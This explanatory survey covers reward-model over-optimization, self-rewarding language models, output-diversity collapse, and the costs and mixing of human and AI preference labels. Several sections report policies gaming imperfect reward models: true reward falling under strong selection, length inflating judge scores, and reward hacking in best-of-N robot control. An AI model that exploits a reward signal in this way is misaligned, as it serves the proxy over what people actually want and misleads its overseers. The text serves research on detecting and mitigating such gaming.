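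Collecting enough human labels to measure over-optimization is too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then selected responses with a smaller model and scored the selected responses with the gold one.

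The true reward rose and then fell, following the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the original policy, which for best-of-N grows roughly with $\log N$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, sets how strongly the errors pull it down. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone.

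The table applies the formula with invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Draws | KL, in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is very flat. Sixteen draws give 90% of the largest possible gain, so a developer who stops early loses little.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000, so the fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and withstood strong selection better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at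 almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and moves the policy much further for the same gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth, found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

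These experiments treat a gold model, which is a reward model trained on human labels, as the ground truth. They measure how far a small model departs from those labels, but not how well the labels reflect what people really want.

### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best attainable reward depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed, they proved that the average gain over the original policy is at most

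$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further does not raise this limit and risks over-optimization. Doubling the comparisons raises the useful divergence by at most 0.69 nats, about as much as doubling N adds to the divergence in best-of-N.

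They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The data clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

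The decline can come early when the reward model is weak. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a small reward model to select among them. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual responses. The penalty is the prediction error of a second network, which they trained on typical responses to school math problems (GSM8K) to predict the reward model's internal features. This error is larger for responses unlike those in the training data. The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

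| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the last two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. These are extreme cases, because the reward model was evidently poor at identifying good answers there. When the reward model suits the task better, strong selection can be harmless, as it mostly was for the chosen responses when Xiao and colleagues sampled 400 responses per prompt.

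### Ensembles, softer selection and fresh labels

Using several reward models instead of one makes selecting a bad answer less likely, if the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares ways of combining the models' scores for best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree, prevented any visible over-optimization. Taking the average did not prevent it when 25% of the training labels were wrong, presumably because one very high score can still raise the average.

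An ensemble of reward models, like a vote among AI judges, keeps any error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not prevent several kinds of it, because the members shared the same errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that best fits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

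Another remedy is to select less strictly. Soft best-of-N picks a response at random, favoring those with higher scores, much as RSO does when $\beta$ is above zero. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidate actions for models that control robots. No setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations, so the benefit was modest. Aouad and colleagues also found that a softer form of selection followed the same law as best-of-N, which suggests that the comparisons limit the peak more than the selection rule does.

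Fresh labels address the cause more directly. As the policy changes, the developer can have people compare its new responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. One round gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, so $k$ rounds gain

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

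The new labels add $\beta d \log k$ to the reward, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. This formula must fail for very large $k$. The new labels do not affect the ordinary noise in $\alpha$.

### Traits that accompany quality

Selection also spreads traits that good responses happen to share, even if the traits don't make them good. Suppose 20% of a model's responses end with a question, and these are always better than the rest. The winner of N draws lacks the trait only if every draw lacks it, which happens with probability $0.8^N$. The trait therefore appears in 59% of best-of-4 winners and 97% of best-of-16 winners.

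Selection also makes a trait more common when its link to quality is weaker. Suppose half of the top tenth of responses end with a question, and one in six of the rest do, which again makes 20% overall. The share among winners is 28% with four draws and 44% with 16. As the number of draws, N, grows, it approaches 50%, the trait's share among the top tenth.

Pairing the best response with the worst makes the trait more conspicuous. With four draws in the first example, the chosen response has the trait and the rejected one lacks it in 59% of pairs, while the reverse never happens. Those pairs give the policy no evidence that the closing question wasn't the reason for the label. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee report in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that selection can amplify traits that labellers do not favor for their own sake.

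Repeated rounds add up in the same way. With four draws and perfect learning in each round, the trait's share would go from 20% to 59%, then to 97%. After a third round, only about one response in 1.6 million would lack it. A developer who wanted to reverse the trend would then have almost no responses without the trait to label.

### Models that label their own responses

In the most self-contained form of repeated selection, one model both writes and labels the responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) hoped that as a model got better at following instructions, it would also get better at judging, so each round would produce better labels than the last.

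The researchers began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each one out of 5, three times. Under the judging prompt, a response earned one point for relevance, another for covering much of the question, and so on. The researchers averaged the three scores, paired the best response with the worst, dropped ties and trained with DPO. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942, which gave three models including the initial fine-tuned one.

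| | First model (SFT) | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The model became a slightly better judge, although it received no new examples of judging. The win rate is harder to interpret because GPT-4 was the judge and the figures aren't corrected for response length, which more than doubled. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, but they too may have favored longer answers. Math and science scores fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judgments.

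### Why the labels lose contrast

DPO raises the quality of the model's worst responses along with its best, so the responses in later pairs differ less in quality. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score every pair. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size.

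Labels become less reliable as the gap in quality between two responses shrinks. Suppose the random error in a judge's score has a standard deviation of half a point. If one response is truly a full point better, the judge ranks the two correctly 92% of the time. If it is only a ninth of a point better, the judge is right 56% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

A model learns less from a pair of responses, even a correctly labeled one, when it represents the two in almost the same way, because raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other nearly cancel out. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on the size of the update that shrinks as the two representations get closer.

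The remedy is to compare the worst responses from the initial and current models and use the lower-scoring one as the rejected response. The full method also trains a temporary model on these pairs and uses its best response as the chosen one if that scores higher. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the SFT model scored 8.7%.

| Training in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
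|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the top-scoring response | 9.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Self-rewarding with rejects from the initial model | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

The full method reached 27.9% in two rounds, which took about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the improvement came from the older rejected responses. Ordinary self-rewarding kept improving through the fourth round, so the loss of contrast slowed learning but didn't stop it. Fine-tuning on the winners alone produced a model that scored below the SFT model.

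The older rejected answers have the same drawback as pairs from a stronger and a weaker model. The policy may learn to tell the two sources apart, for example by length. The full method's answers were again longer than those from ordinary self-rewarding.

Other successors change how the model judges itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution, because judging whole answers had worked poorly for math. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) makes the model's different internal measures of quality agree, though measures that agree can still be wrong. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026), the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher writes new problems, checks them and guides the student's answers. Averaging filters out changes in the student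 that don't last, but a persistent error would still reach the teacher.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a simplified case in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. Each round of training aims to double the difference in log-probability between two responses, which squares their odds. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This is useful if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but when that answer is wrong, training drives the right answer's probability toward zero.

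### Loss of diversity

Selection needs candidates that differ, but training on selected responses tends to make a model's responses more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this loss of diversity in Olmo 3 7B by drawing 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculating how much they differed in meaning. The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT and hardly any afterwards. The version that answers directly lost 38% in SFT, 23% in DPO and 5% in reinforcement learning.

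Preference training is therefore only part of the cause. The reasoning version's SFT data came from two teacher models, while the other version's data came from more sources. Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers, where the loss is desirable, but Karouzos and colleagues found that correct outputs had also become more alike. On GSM8K, 16 answers contained about as much variety as 1.3 completely different ones, which leaves best-of-16 very little to choose from. The wording often stayed varied, so a check on vocabulary would not detect the problem.

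Olmo 3 went through each stage once. Repeated rounds can narrow a model further. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes how selection shrinks the pool of candidates, and correct alternatives become harder to recover if the answer the model currently favors is wrong. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which diversity fell even as math and coding scores rose. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) finds that unchecked training on a model's own text makes surface markers more common while complex syntax disappears.

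Some models lose diversity faster than others. *Break Step* (2026) compares small base models in a loop where each generation trains on filtered text from the previous one. With the same random seed reused each time, StableLM models lost vocabulary diversity fastest and SmolLM2 slowest. Selection can also slow the loss if it takes diversity into account. In *DIVE* (2025), a version with this kind of selection stayed more diverse than the ordinary version in every round, and the gap grew over time.

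### Information from outside the loop

These declines are not inevitable, because most developers bring in information that the model didn't produce. This matters partly because the bound from Aouad and colleagues covers every possible use of a fixed set of comparisons, so relabelling responses with a model that learned only from those comparisons can't get past it. Real models also contain a great deal of information from pretraining, which is probably why self-rewarding works at all for a few rounds. New human labels, a different judge or a program that checks answers can all add more.

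An outside judge helps only if it is good enough. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with a separate 6-billion-parameter judge, results were about the same, but a 13-billion-parameter judge improved both ordinary self-rewarding and their own method.

Checking answers can preserve diversity as well as accuracy. When developers trained Olmo 3's base model directly with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, it kept 93% of its diversity on average. But this model skipped SFT and DPO, and its stories were no better than the base model's. Checking answers also doesn't always prevent narrowing. In the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, the same kind of training removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, as the model settled on one correct way to solve each problem.

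Mixing data from several sources also helps, as Meta found when it added responses from earlier rounds back into Llama 2's training. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divides a fixed amount of data among 1 to 16 small models, then trains them repeatedly on their combined output. A single model predicted text best at the start but got worse quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, and the best number of models rose over time.

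## What labels cost and how to divide the work

New human labels add information that a model training on its own judgments lacks, but they cost far more than AI labels. A developer who uses both kinds has to decide which pairs people should label.

### From the 2023 estimate to current prices

Lee and colleagues estimated what it cost in 2023 to label one pair of summaries. The AI labeller saw each pair in both orders, and each pass took 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, so one label cost

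$$2 \times \frac{830 \times 0.03 + 61 \times 0.06}{1000} = \$0.057.$$

Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words. At that rate, paying a person to compare two summaries of a post, 304 words of reading in total, would cost $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as an AI label.

The paper lists several costs that its estimate leaves out: training annotators, having several people judge each pair, hiring experts instead of crowdworkers, and setting up the AI labelling. With three annotators per pair, the human label would cost $2.01. The AI figure also looks too low. Labelling with written reasoning takes two calls for each ordering of the pair, but the calculation counts the prompt only once. Counting it twice would bring the AI label to about $0.11, still a sixth of the price of a label from one human annotator.

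AI labels have become much cheaper since then. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with both prices halved for batches of requests that can wait. With the token counts from 2023, a label from Opus 5.5 costs 0.9 cents, or 0.5 cents in a batch. A label from Claude Fable 5.1, which is listed at $10 and $50, costs 2.3 cents.

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that an AI label costs less than $0.01. He uses GPT-4o as his example of a frontier model, but it is now well behind the frontier. A label from Opus 5.5 still costs less than $0.01 if the explanation is short, but one from Fable 5.1 does not.

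### A budget for 50,000 pairs

Suppose a developer wants one preference pair for each of 50,000 prompts. The prompts average 200 tokens and the responses 400. A policy with 8 billion parameters writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model of the same size scores them. Opus 5.5 then compares the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses twice, once in each order. Each comparison takes 1,300 input tokens, including 300 tokens of instructions, and 100 output tokens. People check 2,500 of the pairs, or 5%.

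For the two small models, the budget uses the prices that the hosting company Groq charged for an 8-billion-parameter model in July 2026: $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens. These prices come from Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, who also estimate $1.30 for a human comparison, based on what crowdworkers earned for a 2022 dataset. Opus 5.5 runs at the batch price. Generation then costs

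$$800{,}000 \times \frac{200 \times 0.05 + 400 \times 0.08}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$33.60.$$

The table shows this budget and three variations on it. In the third column, the judge writes 2,000 tokens before each verdict instead of 100. In the fourth, the policy writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the reward model and judge see only the answers. In the last, the policy costs as much per token as Opus 5.5.

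| | Basic budget | Judge reasons at length | Policy reasons at length | Expensive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 800,000 responses | $34 | $34 | $546 | $3,520 |
| Scoring them | $24 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| Labelling 50,000 pairs | $360 | $2,260 | $360 | $360 |
| Human checks on 2,500 pairs | $3,250 | $3,250 | $3,250 | $3,250 |
| Total | $3,668 | $5,568 | $4,180 | $7,154 |

In the basic budget, human checks cover 5% of the pairs but account for 89% of the cost. Human labels for all 50,000 pairs would cost $65,000, or $500,000 if experts labeled them at $10 per pair. The budget leaves out staff time and failed attempts, and is based on every prompt yielding a usable pair. If filters on score and length removed half the prompts, the three machine costs would double for the same 50,000 pairs.

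Labelling is the largest machine cost in the basic budget because Opus 5.5 costs 125 times as much per output token as the small policy. Generation and scoring together would cost as much as labelling only with 100 responses per prompt.

Generation costs more than labelling when the policy is expensive or writes long responses, as the last two columns show, and also when the judge is cheap. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, with batches at half price. At those prices, labelling all 50,000 pairs would cost $9.

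Long reasoning by the judge makes labelling six times as expensive. If the policy and the judge cost the same per token, labelling costs more than generation once the judge writes more than about 3,260 tokens per verdict. A developer can limit this cost by using long reasoning only where it is likely to help. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) does this for product labels in online shopping, choosing a quick answer, a reasoned answer or a person for each item. If a fifth of the pairs in the budget needed long reasoning, labelling would cost $740 instead of $2,260.

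The cost also depends on how the judge is used. If Opus 5.5 replaced the reward model and rated each of the 16 responses separately, with a 100-token explanation for each, the ratings would cost $2,240, nearly six times the combined cost of scoring and labelling in the basic budget.

### What repeated votes buy

Banerjee and colleagues report the actual costs of a similar dataset. They generated conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model for $15.56, then spent $1,052.67 on having Qwen3-32B judge 105,882 pairs. Judging cost 68 times as much as generation because the judge voted 32 times on each pair, in random order, and wrote about 390 tokens per vote.

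A single vote per pair would have cost $33. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so one vote would have given the majority label for about 92% of pairs. The other 31 votes on each pair cost $1,020 in total and changed the label for about 8% of pairs, or 12 cents per changed label. That is far cheaper than asking a person, but repeated votes can't correct a bias that affects every vote.

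They then compared human and AI labels at equal budgets. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, using SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI-labelled data did at least as well as every human dataset. The best human dataset did better on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and human data never caught up on summaries.

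The comparison is between whole datasets, which differ in their responses as well as their labels. The human-labelled responses came from other sources, including Reddit comments in one case, and a few hundred examples are very few for SFT. Some of the advantage of the AI-labelled data may therefore come from the responses themselves. An AI judge also evaluated the results.

### Pooling human and AI labels

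Combining human and AI labels in one training set has not helped so far. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on all 92,000 human comparisons of summaries and an equal number labelled by AI. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters showed no clear preference between the two policies.

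Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and AI labels, spending 95% to 99% of it on human labels. AI labels cost so little that they outnumber human labels by nearly seven to one even at the 95% split. In almost every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of comparisons when trained on mixtures, 59% when trained on human-labelled data alone and 72% when trained on AI-labelled data alone.

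Neither experiment used the human labels to find or correct the AI's mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest training with AI feedback first, then collecting human preferences on the improved policy's responses, but they did not test this. Other researchers have tried having people label only certain pairs.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

An AI labeller gets most easy pairs right, so human labels are more useful on the difficult ones. To find those pairs without labelling everything by hand, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses cases where a reward model's scores contradict the labels it was trained on.

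An AI model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels. For each training pair, they then calculate the margin, which is the reward model's score for the response the AI chose minus its score for the one it rejected. A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A margin near zero or below means the reward model could not learn the label, which may be wrong. The researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative margins, and people then label pairs by hand, starting with the lowest remaining margins.

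The researchers train the next reward model on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated several times, and on AI-labelled pairs with large margins. They leave out most of the doubtful AI labels. They repeat the process for several rounds on a quarter of the data, then use the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

The experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the AI labeller. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO-trained model's responses to the SFT model's.

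| Labels used for DPO | Share labelled by people | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 0% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, random pairs relabelled | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, targeted pairs relabelled | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels beat the same number of random ones on both tasks. In the budget above, labelling 6% of the pairs by hand would cost $3,900, slightly more than the human checks. The lead over the all-human dataset may come from the reward model that produced the final targeted labels, which could smooth out random errors, while the human labels went into DPO unchanged.

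Human labels added little accuracy unless they were repeated to give them extra weight and doubtful labels were removed. Over five rounds on the dialogue data, the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels. This may also help explain why pooling fails, since a few corrections have little effect among many uncorrected AI labels.

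The savings may be smaller with ordinary annotators, because the labels in the newer test were probably much less noisy than usual. The final reward models in that test matched 91.8% of the test labels for dialogue and 89.6% for summaries. In Google's experiment, reward models trained entirely on human labels matched only 72% to 79% on data from the same two sources.

The method also relies on the AI's mistakes looking unusual. If a judge consistently prefers markdown, the reward model learns to prefer it too, so the wrong labels get large positive margins and people never see those pairs. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of large-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 50,000, that is fewer than 50 pairs, which is enough to reveal a judge that is often wrong but not a bias of a few percentage points. A developer could catch more mistakes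 by also sending people a few hundred randomly chosen pairs.

*SCOPE* (2026) describes another way to choose which pairs people label. The AI judge abstains when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which is set to keep the error rate among its accepted verdicts below a chosen level. Such a guarantee normally requires human-labelled examples that resemble the new pairs, so the developer has to set the threshold again when the policy changes.

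### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A developer can also use a random human sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it during training. Xia and colleagues do this with a modified DPO loss. Let $\ell(\hat z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with the AI's label and $\ell(z)$ the loss with a person's label. With $M$ pairs labelled by AI and $n$ labelled by people, the corrected loss is

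$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big].$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the AI-labelled pairs. For the second sum, the AI also labels the human-labelled pairs, and the bracket measures how much the loss changes when its label replaces the human one. The weight $w_j$ corrects for the fact that different models generated the responses in the two datasets. It is the probability of the pair of responses under the model used for the AI-labelled data, divided by its probability under the model used for the human-labelled data.

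The bracket is zero when the AI and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals $-h_j$, where $h_j$ is the policy's DPO margin, $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, in favor of the AI's choice. The correction therefore adds $w_j h_j/n$ to the loss for each disagreement, which pushes the policy toward the person's choice. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this push does not weaken as the margin changes, so a flexible policy could keep lowering the loss by shifting the margin ever further toward the person's choice on those few pairs. This cannot happen in the proofs, which assume bounded rewards, but in practice a developer would have to watch for overfitting.

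The method also assumes that both datasets use the same kinds of prompts, that the human-labelled responses cover the types of response in the AI-labelled data, and that the human labels represent the preferences the developer wants. Under these and other conditions, the part of the error due to the human sample shrinks with $(\nu/n)^{1/4}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement reduces this part of the error as much as doubling the number of human labels.

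When people and an AI judge divide the labeling, the quality of the combined labels depends heavily on the judge. Suppose people label 2,500 pairs of responses and choose the longer response 50% of the time, while the judge labels another 47,500 pairs and chooses the longer response 55% of the time.

| How the developer estimates people's preference for length | Typical error |
|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 5 points |
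| 2,500 human labels alone | 1.0 points |
| Corrected, judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs | 0.9 points |
| Corrected, judge disagrees with people on 5% of pairs | 0.5 points |

Correction removes the bias in both cases, but a judge that disagrees with people on a fifth of the pairs adds little information beyond the human labels.

Xia and colleagues tested their method with deliberately biased judges. For summaries, the judge was a small Qwen model that received a bonus for choosing longer text and agreed with the target labels 63% of the time. The target labels made up 20% of the data and came from Claude Haiku 5.5, standing in for people. According to Haiku, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% for corrected DPO and 81.6% for DPO on target labels alone. By Haiku's figures, the correction closed less than a third of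 the gap between ordinary DPO and DPO on target labels alone. With GPT-6 Luna as a separate judge, the three win rates were 71.9%, 74.1% and 77.2%.

Correction made better use of the target labels than plain mixing. With Haiku as judge, corrected DPO with 10% target labels won 73.4% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO with 30% won 72.5%. Setting the estimated density ratio to one lowered the win rate by only 0.6 points, well within the statistical error, so the weights mattered less than one might expect from the theory. For dialogue, the gain over ordinary DPO was 2.6 points with Haiku as judge and 1.6 with GPT, and each win rate had a margin of error of 1.9 points.

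Each result comes from a single trained policy, and the judges were much worse than those a developer would normally choose. The main comparisons also lack a policy trained on the 20% of target labels alone, which would show whether the biased AI labels added anything.

### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

The previous method takes the pairs as given. Du and colleagues' nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) chooses which pairs the judge should label, so that the judge's votes provide as much information as possible about human preferences.

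They assume that a person prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(x^\top\theta)$, where $x$ describes the difference between the two responses and $\theta$ gives the human weight on each feature. The judge's probability is $\sigma(x^\top\theta + v^\top a)$. The extra features $v$ describe where the judge departs from people, and $a$ measures by how much. The judge's votes therefore carry information about both $\theta$ and $a$, and some of it can't be separated. What remains for the human preferences is

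$$I = A - C D^{-1} C^\top.$$

Here $A$ is the information we would have about $\theta$ if we knew the judge's bias, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap.

Suppose $x$ is the difference in quality and $v$ the difference in length. If the better response is longer by the same amount in every pair, a vote for it could be due to either quality or length. The subtracted term then equals $A$, and we can learn nothing about quality from the judge's votes alone. If the better response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest, $C$ is zero and no information is lost.

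NAOD chooses pairs to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(G I^{-1}\big),$$

where $G$ gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy more. The researchers first estimate the features and weights from old pairs with both human and judge labels. They then give every candidate pair a weight between 0 and 1, adjust the weights with a standard optimization algorithm, and keep the pairs with the largest weights, swapping in others where that helps. After the judge has labelled the selected pairs, they estimate $\theta$ and $a$ together, using a small set of new human labels as well.

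The test used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, along with stored verdicts from 17 judges. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 new human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Policy error is the gap between the policy implied by the learned reward and the one implied by a reward fitted to separate human data.

| How pairs were selected | Policy error (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
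|---|---|---|
| No judge labels, new human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Pairs with the most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most information, ignoring overlap with bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29% less policy error than the same design without the adjustment for bias. But the gain in predicting human choices was only 0.06 percentage points, and the researchers did not train a language model on the result. Asking the judge about the most uncertain pairs did worse than choosing pairs at random. Uncertain pairs seem to be a poor choice for a biased judge, though they may be good ones to send to people.

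The method also needs plenty of past data to learn the judge's bias. In a simulation, the simpler design did better when this data was scarce, and NAOD did better only when there were about twice as many past examples as new judge labels.

Selecting pairs carefully saves most developers little money. At the prices in the basic budget, 1,024 judge labels cost about $7, and under the model's assumptions extra labels never reduce the information. A developer with a cheap judge can therefore label every candidate and still estimate the bias jointly. Careful selection matters more when each verdict is expensive, such as when the judge has to search the web or run code. The same calculation might save more if it were used to choose pairs for people to label, but these experiments used it only to choose pairs for the judge.

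### What developers use now

Several developers who publish their methods, including those behind LLM-jp-4, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, now rely mainly on AI labels or simple rules. Anthropic did not give the share of human labels in its January 2026 account of Claude's training.

Other developers combine human and AI feedback. According to Lambert, NVIDIA has used human preferences from the data company Scale AI together with AI feedback for several of its Nemotron models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI labellers nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, plus up to eight already labelled pairs as examples, so one careful human label can influence many AI labels. In the final stage, it added models that could search the web.

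Lambert advises developers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. He also describes a shift toward on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This gives the student much more feedback per response than a single preference label and doesn't require pairs of responses, but the student learns the teacher's preferences, whether or not people share them. Developers of recent models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use forms of distillation.
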